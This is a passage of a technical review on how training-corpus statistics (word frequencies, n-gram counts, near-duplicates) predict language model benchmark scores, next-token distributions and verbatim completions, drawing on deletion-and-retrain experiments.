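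Both studies used existing models, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of frequency. For example, common numbers tend to be small or round, which also makes them easier to calculate with.

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, trained their own models so that they could vary the corpus and keep the training method the same. They measured how well a corpus matches a benchmark with *unigram cross-entropy* (UCE), which uses only the frequencies of single words:

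UCE(Q, P) = −Σ Q(w) × log₂ P(w)

Here Q(w) is word w's share of all the words in the benchmark, and P(w) is its share of the corpus. The sum runs over every word in the benchmark, and a lower result means a closer match. Suppose a tiny benchmark contains only "glacier" and "melts", equally often. If each word makes up 1/1,024 of a corpus, the UCE is 10 bits. If "glacier" makes up only 1/4,096 of another corpus, it contributes 12 bits instead of 10, and the average rises to 11. A difference of one bit means that the benchmark's words are, on average, half as common in the second corpus. (The average here is a geometric mean.)

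UCE can also be written as H(Q) + D(Q‖P). The first term is the entropy of the benchmark's vocabulary and is the same for every corpus. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the corpus frequencies are from the benchmark's. UCE is therefore suitable for comparing corpora on one benchmark, but not for comparing benchmarks with each other.

Kim and colleagues trained models with 400 million, 1.33 billion and 3.36 billion parameters on 8.5, 26 and 60 billion tokens respectively. They trained each size separately on three collections of web text: FineWeb-Edu, which is heavily filtered to favour educational pages; DCLM, which is also heavily filtered; and the older C4. They also trained the smallest model on a fourth corpus, OpenWebText. The table gives results for the largest model on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and on HellaSwag, in which the model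 picks the most plausible continuation of a description of an everyday situation.

| Corpus | ARC-Easy, UCE | ARC-Easy, accuracy | HellaSwag, UCE | HellaSwag, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 11.19 bits | 73.7% | 11.21 bits | 46.6% |
| DCLM | 11.55 bits | 70.2% | 11.06 bits | 48.5% |
| C4 | 11.65 bits | 60.8% | 11.04 bits | 49.0% |

On both benchmarks, a lower UCE goes with higher accuracy, although the corpora rank in opposite orders on the two. Nearly every word in the benchmarks occurs in all three corpora, so missing vocabulary doesn't explain the difference. On ARC-Easy, the 0.35-bit difference between FineWeb-Edu and DCLM means that the test's words are about 28% more common in FineWeb-Edu.

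Kim and colleagues compared UCE with other measures of overlap on nine benchmarks, and UCE ranked the three corpora correctly on all of them. A version based on bigrams got seven right, and TF-IDF only one. The nine benchmarks produced only three different rankings, however, so this is less evidence than it seems. On MMLU, all three models also scored about 25%, the result expected from guessing. When OpenWebText is included, UCE makes an error on SWAG, a benchmark similar to HellaSwag. OpenWebText had a slightly lower UCE than C4, but the model trained on it scored about one point lower.

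### Selecting documents by their words

Corpora differ in many ways besides word frequency, so Kim and colleagues also varied UCE within a corpus. They combined the vocabulary of seven benchmarks, including ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, into one target. For each document r, they calculated how the corpus's UCE would change without it:

ΔH(r) = UCE(Q, P without r) − UCE(Q, P)

A negative value means the corpus would match the target better without the document. The researchers kept the 20% of documents with the highest values and trained new models on 70 billion tokens from this selection. They trained control models on the same number of tokens from a random selection. The table shows average accuracy over three runs, on the seven target benchmarks and on four others.

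| Corpus and model size | Target, random | Target, selected | Others, random | Others, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM, 1.34B | 58.9% | 62.5% | 46.6% | 46.2% |
| DCLM, 3.33B | 63.0% | 66.3% | 48.8% | 49.6% |
| FineWeb-Edu, 1.34B | 59.1% | 61.9% | 42.6% | 43.4% |
| FineWeb-Edu, 3.33B | 62.8% | 64.6% | 44.9% | 45.6% |

Selecting documents raised scores on the target benchmarks by 1.8 to 3.6 points and changed the average score on the other benchmarks by less than one point. Because the training method and number of tokens were the same, this is good evidence that the choice of documents caused the gain.

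It is less clear that the gain was specific to the target, because a general improvement would hardly have shown up on some of the other benchmarks. The smaller models scored about 20% on CommonsenseQA, which is chance for its five-option questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the control models scored about 62%, roughly what a model would get by always answering "yes". The models did much better than chance on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. There, selection raised the smaller models' accuracy by 3.6 to 3.7 points, as much as on the target benchmarks.

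A second selection of documents gives better evidence that the target matters. Kim and colleagues chose documents to match LAMBADA, BoolQ and SocialIQA (a test about social situations). The 3.33-billion-parameter models trained on them scored 1.2 to 1.9 points above the control models on these three benchmarks, but about 1.7 points below them on the original seven. If the method had only removed bad documents, the scores on the original seven should have risen too. But the first selection had helped almost as much as the second on the three new targets.

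### Word overlap, quality or topic?

Corpus quality alone can't explain the results, since C4 was the worst of the three corpora on ARC-Easy and the best on HellaSwag. Word overlap doesn't seem to explain the size of the differences either. In the selection experiments on the 1.34-billion-parameter models, lowering UCE by one bit was associated with a gain of about 14 points for DCLM and 8 for FineWeb-Edu. If the same rates applied to ARC-Easy, the 0.35-bit difference between FineWeb-Edu and DCLM would account for 3 to 5 points, and the actual difference was 3.5. The 0.10-bit difference between DCLM and C4 would account for only 0.8 to 1.4 points, but DCLM scored 9.4 points higher. This calculation is rough because the rates are averages over seven benchmarks, but it suggests that most of DCLM's advantage over C4 came from something other than single-word frequencies.

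Contamination is another possible explanation. Kim and colleagues removed every DCLM document that shared a 13-gram with the benchmarks (0.13% of documents), repeated the selection and retrained the 1.34-billion-parameter model. Its advantage over the control fell only from 4.1 to 3.4 points. They conclude that this rules out contamination, but the evidence from Spiesberger and colleagues suggests that a 13-gram search would miss nearly all paraphrased questions.

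Topic is harder to separate from vocabulary, but comparing two other selection methods helps. DSIR scores documents by their words and bigrams, while BETR selects documents whose vectors are similar to those of the benchmark questions. On DCLM, both lowered UCE from 11.17 to 11.08 bits, but the 1.34-billion-parameter model scored 59.9% on the target benchmarks with DSIR and 63.0% with BETR. BETR even scored slightly higher than selection by UCE, which had lowered UCE almost three times as much. In the other three combinations of corpus and model size, selection by UCE scored 0.7 to 1.5 points higher than BETR.

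Part of DSIR's disadvantage arises because it tends to select short documents. Still, the comparison shows that documents can improve a model's score without closely matching the benchmark's word frequencies. Using these frequencies may mainly be a way to find text with suitable content and style that takes little compute.

UCE also fails to predict scores on tests that depend on word order. On BLiMP, a grammar test, DCLM had the lowest UCE of the three corpora, but its model scored 61.0%, compared with 80.5% for C4 and 80.9% for FineWeb-Edu. The main results may not apply to chatbots, because they all come from base models, which had no post-training and mostly answered by giving one of several options the highest probability.

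Kim and colleagues suggest paraphrasing the benchmark questions as a next step, which would change the vocabulary but keep the subject and difficulty roughly the same. If the models' ranking followed the new UCE values, the words themselves would matter. If it stayed the same when the UCE ranking changed, topic or quality would be the better explanation.

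## Predicting a model's next token from counts in its training data

The word frequencies that Kim and colleagues used don't record word order, so they can't predict what a model will write next, but counts of longer sequences might. A model's next-token distribution is the probability it gives each possible next token after a context, and corpus counts can produce a distribution of the same form.

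Two studies compare these distributions directly. Timothy Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, searched a large set of counting rules for the one closest to each of a model's predictions. This method works on new text, but it requires the model's prediction to choose the rule. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, used a single rule fixed in advance, which works only for contexts that occur in the training data.

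### Keeping, dropping and marginalising tokens

An n-gram rule predicts the next token from corpus counts, using some tokens of the context and ignoring others. Each of Nguyen's rules does one of three things with every token in the context:

- **Keep:** only count places in the corpus that have the same token in that position.
- **Drop:** delete the token from the context and close the gap.
- **Marginalise:** accept any single token in that position.

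Nguyen loosely modelled these operations on attention, the mechanism a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) uses to give some earlier tokens more weight than others. Marginalising is for tokens whose exact identity hardly matters, such as "tired" in "the tired dog", since whatever follows that phrase could probably also follow "the furry dog".

Suppose a corpus consists of seven sentences: "the tired dog slept", "the old dog slept", "the big dog slept", "the big dog barked", "the dog barked" and, twice, "the dog ran". After "the tired dog", a model gives "slept" a probability of 0.6, "barked" 0.3 and "ran" 0.1. The table shows what three rules predict for the same context. All three keep "the" and "dog".

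| What the rule does with "tired" | Sequence to look up | slept | barked | ran | Distance from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | the tired dog | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Drop | the dog | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.60 |
| Marginalise | the (any token) dog | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.15 |

The last column is the total variation distance, which is half the summed absolute difference between two distributions:

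TV(p, q) = ½ × Σ |p(t) − q(t)|

For the rule that marginalises "tired", the distance is ½ × (|0.6 − 0.75| + |0.3 − 0.25| + |0.1 − 0|), or 0.15. This is the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. Here, 0.05 would move from "barked" to "slept", and 0.10 from "ran" to "slept". The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no token in common.

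Nguyen calls the rule with the smallest distance the optimal rule, which in this example is the one that marginalises "tired". A simpler measure is whether the rule and the model have the same most probable token. The rules that keep or marginalise "tired" predict "slept", as the model does, while the rule that drops it predicts "ran".

### Agreement on children's stories and Wikipedia

Nguyen's main experiments used TinyStories, a 480-million-token dataset of simple children's stories generated by GPT-4. Nguyen trained a 160-million-parameter model on it for four passes, then tested the model on 100 stories that weren't in the training data, which gave about 22,000 predictions. The table shows how often the optimal rule and the model had the same top choice. Each column corresponds to a limit on how many of the most recent tokens the rules could use.

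| Rules to choose from | 1 token | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backoff only | 30.0% | 48.7% | 54.6% | 56.7% |
| Keep the last few tokens | 30.0% | 52.2% | 61.5% | 65.6% |
| Keep or drop each token | 30.0% | 53.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| Keep, drop or marginalise each token | 30.0% | 54.3% | 68.8% | 78.0% |

Backoff is a single rule that always uses the longest run of recent tokens found in the training data. In the other rows, the rule can differ from one prediction to the next.

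The model's top choice was the actual next token in the story 69.6% of the time, which is less often than the optimal rule agreed with the model's top choice. The rules matched the model's whole distribution less closely. With the full set of rules, the average distance from the model's distribution fell from 0.738 with one token of context to 0.274 with seven, which still leaves more than a quarter of the probability on the wrong tokens.

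One story contained the sentence "Roxy loved to climb". For the last word, both the model and the optimal rule predicted "play". The rule matched a full stop, any one token and then "loved to", so it could use training sentences about any character who loved to do something, not just Roxy.

Nguyen repeated the test with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and 4.4 billion tokens of Wikipedia. With seven tokens of context, the optimal rule agreed with the model on 65.0% of predictions and backoff on 43.9%. Backoff had the same 43.9% agreement with four tokens, so longer matches didn't improve it, probably because they are based on very few examples.

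Model size made little difference to agreement with the optimal rule. Across three sizes from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, agreement ranged from 77.9% to 78.2% on TinyStories and from 63.8% to 65.0% on Wikipedia, although the larger models predicted the text better.

### Choosing the rule after seeing the prediction

The 78% figure needs careful interpretation because Nguyen chooses the optimal rule after seeing the model's prediction, by finding the rule closest to it. Nguyen counts 378 rules for seven tokens of context, which seems to leave out most of the rules for shorter contexts. Including those would bring the total to 610. With either count, there are many rules that could match the prediction.

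Nguyen points out that if there were one rule for every token in the vocabulary, each predicting its own token with certainty, some rule would always agree with the model's top choice. But such rules would do badly on total variation distance. If the model split its probability evenly between two tokens, a rule that was certain of one of them would be 0.5 away. Nguyen therefore treats the fall in average distance as evidence that the larger sets approximate the model better. This check is reasonable but incomplete, because adding rules to a set can never increase the smallest distance.

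The rules that keep the last few tokens use the same counts as backoff and differ only in that Nguyen chooses the context length after seeing the prediction. In the table, this difference alone raises agreement by 8.9 percentage points with seven tokens. Allowing tokens to be dropped adds another 5.5 points, and marginalising adds 6.9.

These gains may mean that the model relies on different parts of the context at different times, or just that a bigger set is more likely to contain a good match. One could test this by applying the same selection to counts from children's stories the model had never seen. If agreement were nearly as high, the match would have little to do with the model's own training data.

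Nguyen calls the result a description and not an explanation. A description only requires that some rule fits each prediction afterwards, whereas an explanation requires knowing in advance which rule will fit a given context, and why. Of the four figures for seven tokens, only the 56.7% for backoff comes from a rule fixed before looking at the model's output, so it best measures how well these counts *predict* that output.

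### Contexts on which training runs agree

Nguyen compared five training runs of the model that used the same data in different orders. The comparison covered their predictions after about 6,000 seven-token contexts from the training data, ranging from very rare to very common. When the five runs made similar predictions, a rule that kept the last few tokens usually came close to them, even for rare contexts. The frequency of a context was a less reliable guide to whether a simple rule would work, because the runs disagreed about some fairly common contexts, and their predictions for some contexts that occurred only once matched the counts well.

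Part of this relationship is mathematically necessary. If two runs' predictions are 0.6 apart, no rule can be closer than 0.3 to both. But all five runs could still agree on a prediction that isn't close to any rule. The actual finding is that they seldom did, which also held for six-token contexts from Wikipedia.

Agreement between runs indicates whether some rule will fit, but not which rule or whether the model uses it. The five runs had the same architecture and data, so anything they all learned, including patterns more abstract than n-grams, would make their predictions agree.

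### The distribution that minimises the training loss

Izzo's rule has a stronger theoretical basis. The *empirical next-token distribution* is how often each token follows a given context in the training data, computed as count(context + token) / count(context). It uses the whole context, without dropping tokens, marginalising over them or backing off to a shorter context.

The reason to expect a model to match this distribution is the way pretraining works. At each position, the loss is −ln P(actual next token), and training adjusts the model to make the average loss as low as possible. In the toy corpus above, "the dog" occurs three times, followed by "ran" twice and "barked" once. If a model gives "ran" a probability of p and "barked" the rest, its total loss on these three examples is:

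L = −2 × ln(p) − ln(1 − p)

This comes to 2.08 for p = 0.5, 1.91 for p = 2/3 and 2.51 for p = 0.9. The slope is zero at the minimum, so 2/p = 1/(1 − p), which gives p = 2/3, the share of occurrences in which "ran" comes next.

The same holds for any number of tokens. If q is the empirical distribution for a context and p is the model's, the average loss on that context is H(q) + D(q‖p). The entropy H(q) depends only on the corpus. The divergence D(q‖p) is never negative and is zero only when p = q. A model that could set its prediction for every context separately would therefore reach the lowest possible loss by matching the relative frequencies in the corpus.

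Real models can't do this because they use the same weights for all contexts, so an adjustment that improves one prediction changes others. Sharing weights also lets a model respond sensibly to a context it has never seen. The derivation gives a reason to expect the model's predictions to match the counts, but how closely they match has to be measured.

### Where Pythia matches the counts

Izzo tested Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, using infini-gram to count sequences in the Pile. The developers of Pythia initialised the two largest models incorrectly, so these may have learned less well than they could have.

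Izzo drew a stratified sample of contexts, taking similar numbers from different ranges of length (1 to 64 tokens) and frequency (from one occurrence to more than a million). Where a range contained too few contexts, Izzo took them all. The sample contained 83,963 contexts in total. A random sample would have been uninformative because most of its contexts would have been long and occurred only once. Pythia's training data is split into windows of 2,048 tokens, so the context is at least 20 tokens long at about 99% of positions, and almost all contexts of that length occur only once, apart from those in copies of longer texts. Short or common contexts are much rarer in ordinary text than in Izzo's sample, so percentages of the sample do not apply to ordinary text.

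For 20% of the sample, the total variation distance was 0.0056 or less, which is almost a perfect match. If a context in this group always had the same continuation in the corpus, the model gave that continuation a probability of at least 99.44%. Agreement generally improved with model size and the amount of training.

The closest matches are mostly boilerplate. One is `ref-type="supplementary-`, formatting code that occurs 6.4 million times and almost always has the same next token. Any model that has learned the template will match the counts there. A harder case is `-type="table-fn`, which occurs 5.4 million times and has more than one common continuation. The 12-billion-parameter model's predictions still came within 0.01 of the empirical distribution.

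### Rare contexts and uncertain ones

Many of the mismatches involve rare contexts. "There are some pretty serious challenges, like" occurs once in the Pile, so the empirical distribution gives a probability of 1 to the token that came next. The largest model gave that token almost no probability, and the distance between the two distributions was 1.00. The model's prediction had an entropy of 6.15 nats, equivalent to an even choice among about 470 tokens.

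The model's prediction is clearly more sensible, since many words could come next. A single example gives a poor estimate of what can follow a phrase, and the model hadn't memorised it. Among the tenth of the sample with the largest distances, half of the contexts occurred at most twice.

More surprisingly, the model's prediction was also far from the counts for some very common contexts, which tended to have many plausible continuations. Among contexts that occurred at least 10,000 times, the rank correlation between the entropy of the empirical distribution and its distance from the largest model's prediction was 0.81.

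For example, the Java marker `@Expose` followed by `private String`, which declares a text variable, occurs 14,151 times. The next token begins the variable's name, which could be almost anything. The counts are about as spread out as an even choice among 310 tokens, and the model's prediction as an even choice among 1,000. The distance between them was 0.79. Random variation in the counts can't explain this, because it would produce a distance of only about 0.06 if the 14,151 occurrences were independent draws from 310 equally likely tokens.

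The last layer of a transformer calculates its scores for the whole vocabulary from a much smaller set of numbers, 2,560 of them in one of the Pythia models, which limits the distributions it can produce. Izzo fitted the empirical distributions directly under the same limit, without the rest of the network, and got a far better fit than that of any Pythia model. The limit therefore doesn't explain why the models don't match the empirical distributions more closely, at least on this sample.

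Among common contexts with high entropy, the distance from the model's prediction fell as the context got longer, with a correlation of −0.70. Izzo suggests that a longer input lets a transformer express a wider range of distributions.

Another possible reason is that models are rarely trained on a short context on its own. Izzo gave the model only the line of Java, but in training that line nearly always came after other code, which the model could use to predict the name. The line would have come at the start of a training window, with nothing before it, in only about seven of those 14,151 occurrences. Nguyen's experiment supports this explanation, since a TinyStories model that could use only the latest token matched the bigram counts much more closely than an ordinary model did.

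Izzo also tried counting only occurrences at the start of a training window. The resulting distributions fitted the models worse, probably because there were about 2,000 times fewer examples. Moving the starting point by one token or by 1,024 made almost no difference, so the number of examples mattered, not their position in the window.

Chance differences between training runs also account for some of the mismatch, especially in small models. Predictions from two runs of the 70-million-parameter model differed more from each other, on average, than from the predictions based on counts. The reverse was true for two larger models, which suggests that they depart from the counts systematically.

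### Contexts that never occur in the corpus

If a context doesn't occur in the training data, both counts are zero and their ratio is undefined. This is normal for new text. The full context of a typical chatbot answer is far longer than the median match of six tokens that Liu and colleagues found, so it will almost never be in the corpus. Even if the corpus contains the user's question word for word, the context grows with every token of the answer and soon becomes unique.

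Nguyen used backoff to get a prediction anyway, but Izzo decided against it. Training minimises the loss on the full context, so the argument that a model should match the counts doesn't extend to a shortened context. A backed-off prediction may still be accurate, but there is no comparable reason to expect it.

Both studies also examine only a single next token from a model without post-training. Small differences can add up over a long answer, since each token changes the context for the next one.

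A rule for one specific behaviour can still be useful. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) examines which verb tense OLMo 2 models choose when a sentence mentions a year. It compares these choices with n-gram counts and word co-occurrence counts from the models' training data. The models' choices were closer to both kinds of count than random baselines were.

### Short n-grams first, longer ones later

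Counts from the training data predict a model's next token much better at some stages of training than at others. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) reports that models' predictions first approach the frequencies of single words, then bigram probabilities, and later move away from both. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, found that the pattern continued up to 5-grams in five runs of a model with 124 million parameters.

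The early stages are easy to see in the output. After 100 training steps, 99.8% of the tokens the models generated were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of their completions contained the phrase "of the first". By step 10,000, they were writing sentences such as "This is a great way to make a difference in your life."

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tested whether this order depends on the model's architecture. They trained transformers and two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV, on the same text in the same order. Including existing transformers of up to 12 billion parameters, they had 1,418 snapshots from different points in training. For about 78,000 words in sentences that weren't in the training data, they compared each snapshot's probabilities with backed-off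 n-gram probabilities.

In all three architectures, the correlation peaked first for single words, then for bigrams, and so on up to 5-grams. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter n-grams fell, particularly in larger models. The Mamba and RWKV models had fewer than 200 million parameters, so the evidence for large models comes only from transformers.

Michaelov and colleagues predicted the models' log-probabilities from a word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. These three quantities explained the most variance early in training, when the models were mostly reproducing word frequencies. The peak was 86% to 98%, depending on the model. The share later fell, but after the first steps of training it stayed at 50% or more, even for the largest models.

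These measures explain a lot of variance for how simple they are, but that doesn't show that the predictions come from a particular corpus. The results barely changed when Michaelov and colleagues took the n-gram counts from a corpus the model had not been trained on. The two corpora, the Pile and OpenWebText, aren't independent, because both contain many web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Still, much of the fit seems to come from regularities common to large collections of English.

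Correlations with different n-grams also overlap, because a bigram probability partly reflects the frequency of the word itself:

log P(word | previous word) = log P(word) + PMI(word, previous word)

The predictions of a model that had learned only word frequencies would therefore also correlate with bigram probabilities. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tried to recover these quantities from the internal states of language models. Word frequency was the easiest to recover, and the PMI term was much harder than the full bigram probability, so much of the success in recovering bigram probability may be due to word frequency. Michaelov and colleagues reduced this problem by including word frequency and 5-gram probability in the same regression.

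Changing a model's input gives more direct evidence than a correlation does. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) generated artificial text from the Pile's single-word and bigram frequencies, with no patterns longer than a bigram, and measured how well Pythia models predicted it at different stages of training. The predictions improved until somewhere between step 64 and step 256, then worsened until about step 1,000. The lack of longer patterns has little effect on an early model, which doesn't use them yet, but it harms the predictions of a later model, which relies on them.

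The phases also help explain when training runs agree. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared runs of small Pythia models that started from different random values. The runs quickly became more alike until about step 256, as their predictions approached word frequencies. They then grew apart until about step 2,000, when they were starting to use context. The larger models then slowly converged again, while the smallest hardly did. At the end of training, the runs agreed well on common tokens but differed more on rare ones than they had before training.

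Nguyen's rules show the same order on TinyStories. The distance between the model's predictions and the best rule with up to four tokens of context fell at first and later rose, while the distance to rules with six or seven tokens was still falling when training ended. In a separate experiment, Nguyen trained a larger model until it began to memorise the stories. Its predictions from short contexts got worse, even on the training data. Nguyen therefore suggests stopping training when these predictions get worse, which would allow memorisation to be detected without held-out text.

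Counts can also help predict when a model will learn something. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) used n-gram counts taken before training to predict when three small Pythia models would learn individual facts. Single-word counts mattered more early in training, and longer n-grams mattered more later.

### Copying a pattern from the prompt

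Some predictions depend on text that appears only in the prompt. If a prompt introduces a character called "Zorbel Quint", a name absent from the training data, and later mentions "Zorbel" again, a good model will predict "Quint". Backoff would end up using the frequencies of single words and might predict "the".

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how transformers can predict a token by repeating a sequence from earlier in the text. The mechanism needs two attention heads, which are components that pass information from earlier tokens to later ones, in different layers. Suppose the text contains "Zorbel Quint". The first head adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "Quint" is marked as following "Zorbel". When "Zorbel" appears again, the second head, called an induction head, uses that record to attend to "Quint" and raises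 its probability as the next token.

Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by giving models a sequence of random tokens and then repeating it. A long random sequence almost certainly appears in no corpus, so a model that predicts the repeat correctly must be using the first copy. They stress that these heads are not "memorizing a fixed table of n-gram statistics", because the heads' procedure works for any pair of tokens.

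Training counts stay the same whatever the prompt contains, so they can't capture this. One could also count n-grams in the prompt, but that would measure the output's overlap with the prompt rather than with the training data.

Copying from the prompt can also look like a match with the training data. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a model will probably continue with "sat on the mat". The corpus contains that phrase many times, but the model could equally have copied it from the previous sentence. Changing the prompt to "The cat sang to the moon. The cat" would help distinguish these explanations. If the model continued with "sang to the moon", it would be copying from the prompt even though the corpus counts predict a different continuation.

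Belrose and colleagues saw signs of such learning from the prompt when they tested Pythia models on their artificial text. The larger models had become worse at predicting this text but improved again later in training. After step 8,000, the largest model predicted bigram text better towards the end of a sequence than near the beginning, which suggests that it was learning the sequence's statistics from the preceding tokens.

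Training data still affects whether a model learns to copy. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small transformers on selections of web text that differed in how many passages contained a repeated bigram. Induction heads were stronger when more passages contained one, and none formed when only 30% did. The repeated bigrams gave the models a general ability to copy, which they could apply to words that never appeared in the training data.

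## Removing matching text and retraining the model

Researchers have to retrain a model to test what it would have written if its corpus had been different, because correlations between corpus counts and the model's predictions can't show this.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, ran this test on more than 150,000 passages at once. (The first author, Ken Liu, is not the Liu who led the work on infini-gram and OLMoTrace.) To illustrate the practical problem, Liu (2025), in *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, uses the example of a writer who finds that a chatbot can finish his article word for word. He sues, and the developer hands over ten trillion tokens of training data. The writer then needs a rule for deciding whether his article is in the data, which may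 contain only a paraphrase, a translation or a copy with different capitals.

### Membership and completion

A text is an *n-gram member* of a corpus if it shares at least one n-gram with any text in the corpus. A smaller n makes more texts members. A 50-token passage is a 50-gram member only if the corpus contains an exact copy, but it is a 5-gram member if it shares a single run of five tokens. This definition requires only one match, whereas Meta's contamination rule for Llama 3 depends on how much of a question the matching n-grams cover.

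Researchers run the *completion test* on the model, whereas membership depends only on what the corpus contains. They give the model the first half of a passage, always take its most probable next token, and check whether the output matches the second half exactly. The usual argument for this test is that a model is very unlikely to reproduce a long passage by chance, so a model that does was probably trained on it.

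### The deletion experiment

Liu and colleagues combined the two ideas in four steps:

1. They trained a base model from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu.
2. They gave the model the first 25 tokens of every training document and collected the passages for which it produced the next 25 tokens exactly.
3. They slid a 50-token window along the corpus and deleted every window that shared an n-gram with any of the collected passages.
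4. They trained a new model from scratch on the remaining text and repeated the completion test on the same passages.

They did this with models of four sizes, from 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters, based on GPT-2's design. The smallest base model completed 76,648 passages and the largest 175,813. The table gives results for the 1.6-billion-parameter model, which completed 151,598.

| Shared run that triggers deletion | Edits a near-copy needs to survive | Share of corpus deleted | Still completed exactly | Completed within five edits |
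|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens (exact copy) | 1 | 0.05% | 40.1% | 53.9% |
| 20 tokens | 2 | 0.6% | 8.0% | 14.9% |
| 10 tokens | 5 | 1.6% | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| 5 tokens | 10 | 31% | 1.1% | 1.4% |

An edit replaces, adds or removes one token. The second column gives the smallest number of edits that could hide a near-copy from the filter, calculated from the passage length. One edit to a 50-token passage always leaves at least 25 consecutive tokens unchanged, so the 20-token filter would still catch the copy. Two edits can split the passage into three runs of 16 tokens, which the filter would miss.

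The percentages were similar for the other sizes. Exact deletion left 40% to 48% of completions in place, and the 5-token filter left 1% to 2%. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100-token passages, the retrained model still completed 43% after exact deletion, but only 0.8% after the 10-token filter.

### Why deleted passages came back

To find out where the surviving completions came from, Liu and colleagues picked six at random, two for each of the three weaker filters, and searched the original corpus for text within 20 edits of each. The sample is small because the search takes a lot of compute, but all six completions had close matches in the corpus.

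One passage quotes the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, on the right to a speedy trial. Another document in the corpus quotes the same sentence without the comma after "prosecutions" and with "state" in lower case. If each word and comma is one token, the longest shared run is 19 tokens, so even the 20-token filter would have left this copy in place.

Other passages that the model still reproduced after retraining came from website templates. One begins with "If you want to pay for essay for unique writing" and an essay title, and ends with an offer to write a custom essay on the same title. The corpus contains this advertisement with many other titles. The retrained model could learn the fixed wording from those pages and copy the title from the first half of the passage, much as an induction head would.

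Some templates have only short stretches of fixed text. For example, one word-game help page explains which words a player can form by adding a letter to "amp", and another does the same for "locum". The word that differs between the pages breaks up the shared text so often that no matching run reaches 20 tokens.

After the 5-token filter, most of the remaining completions were predictable patterns. Given "10 x 1 = 10" and "10 x 2 = 20", the model continued the ten times table. It also continued lists of letters, numbered headings and dates. A few completions also required some knowledge. After George Washington and John Adams, the model listed Thomas Jefferson and James Madison with the correct years in office, which it had presumably learned from texts that presented them differently.

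Liu and colleagues checked this shift towards patterns in three ways. As the filter got stricter, GPT-2 XL, an older model with different training data, could complete a growing share of the surviving passages. So could a new model that they trained on a separate part of FineWeb-Edu. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, used as a judge, also classified more of the passages as patterns. Liu and colleagues accept that none of these measures cleanly separates memory from generalisation, but they found no case in which a model had produced a deleted passage creatively.

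### How much a near-copy contributes

Finding a near-copy of a completion in the corpus doesn't prove that the near-copy caused it. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, tested the effect of near-copies directly. They generated artificial 100-token passages and tossed a coin to decide whether to add each one, along with several altered copies, to the data for a model's continued training. They then measured how well the model's probabilities revealed which passages it had trained on, and calculated how many exact copies would have had the same effect.

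A copy with 10% of its tokens replaced counted for 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, depending on the model, and a copy with half of its tokens replaced counted for 0.13 to 0.19. When Shilov and colleagues cut copies into 20-token pieces and scattered them through the training data, the pieces of one copy together counted for 0.48 of an exact copy.

Wording mattered much more than meaning. Replacements that preserved a passage's meaning were only slightly more effective than random ones, and paraphrases seemed to work mainly through the tokens they shared with the original. This supports lexical overlap as an explanation of memorisation, if overlap is taken to include broken and inexact matches.

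Shilov and colleagues also counted near-copies in SlimPajama, a large corpus whose makers had already removed duplicate documents. A passage with 1,000 exact copies had on average another 3,000 copies with about 10% of their tokens changed. If each near-copy has 0.6 times the effect of an exact copy and the effects add up, the 3,000 near-copies have the same effect as 1,800 exact copies. Deleting only the exact copies would then remove just over a third of the total effect, which may help explain why the model could still produce so many of the completions after exact deletion.

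A model can learn to reproduce a text from training data that shares no long n-gram with it. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on recent texts that they had altered so that no long run of tokens matched the original. Some of the models then reproduced the original word for word, and larger models generally did better. Because the altered versions were made from the originals, the training data still contained the originals' content in a form that an n-gram search would miss.

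### What the deletions establish

The model did not need exact copies in the corpus to complete 40% of these passages, which counts against exact copies as a full explanation. The copies may still have contributed to the original completions as some of many similar texts, as with the Apache licence.

Shorter matches account for far more of the completions. The 10-token filter stopped 97% of them by deleting 1.6% of the corpus. Losing so little text is unlikely to have damaged the model's general abilities, so most of the completions probably depended on text that shared at least ten consecutive tokens with the passages. The experiment doesn't show which documents mattered, because the filter deleted all the matching text at once.

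The 5-token filter gives weaker evidence because it also deleted much unrelated text. Each 50-token passage contains 46 five-token sequences, so the filter searched for up to 7 million sequences, many of them ordinary English. For example, the essay advertisement contains "If you want to pay", so the filter deleted sentences about paying for a train ticket or a meal if they began with those words. It removed about 10 billion tokens in total.

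Liu and colleagues report no control run in which they deleted the same amount of unrelated text, so losing nearly a third of the corpus may itself explain part of the drop. But the main result doesn't depend on this filter, since the 10-token filter had already reduced the completions to 2.6%.

Chance also accounts for some of the drop. Liu and colleagues trained five models on the corpus without the exact copies, and each completed 40% to 44% of the passages, but not always the same ones. The second model completed only 82% of the passages that the first completed, and 23% of the full set were completed by all five.

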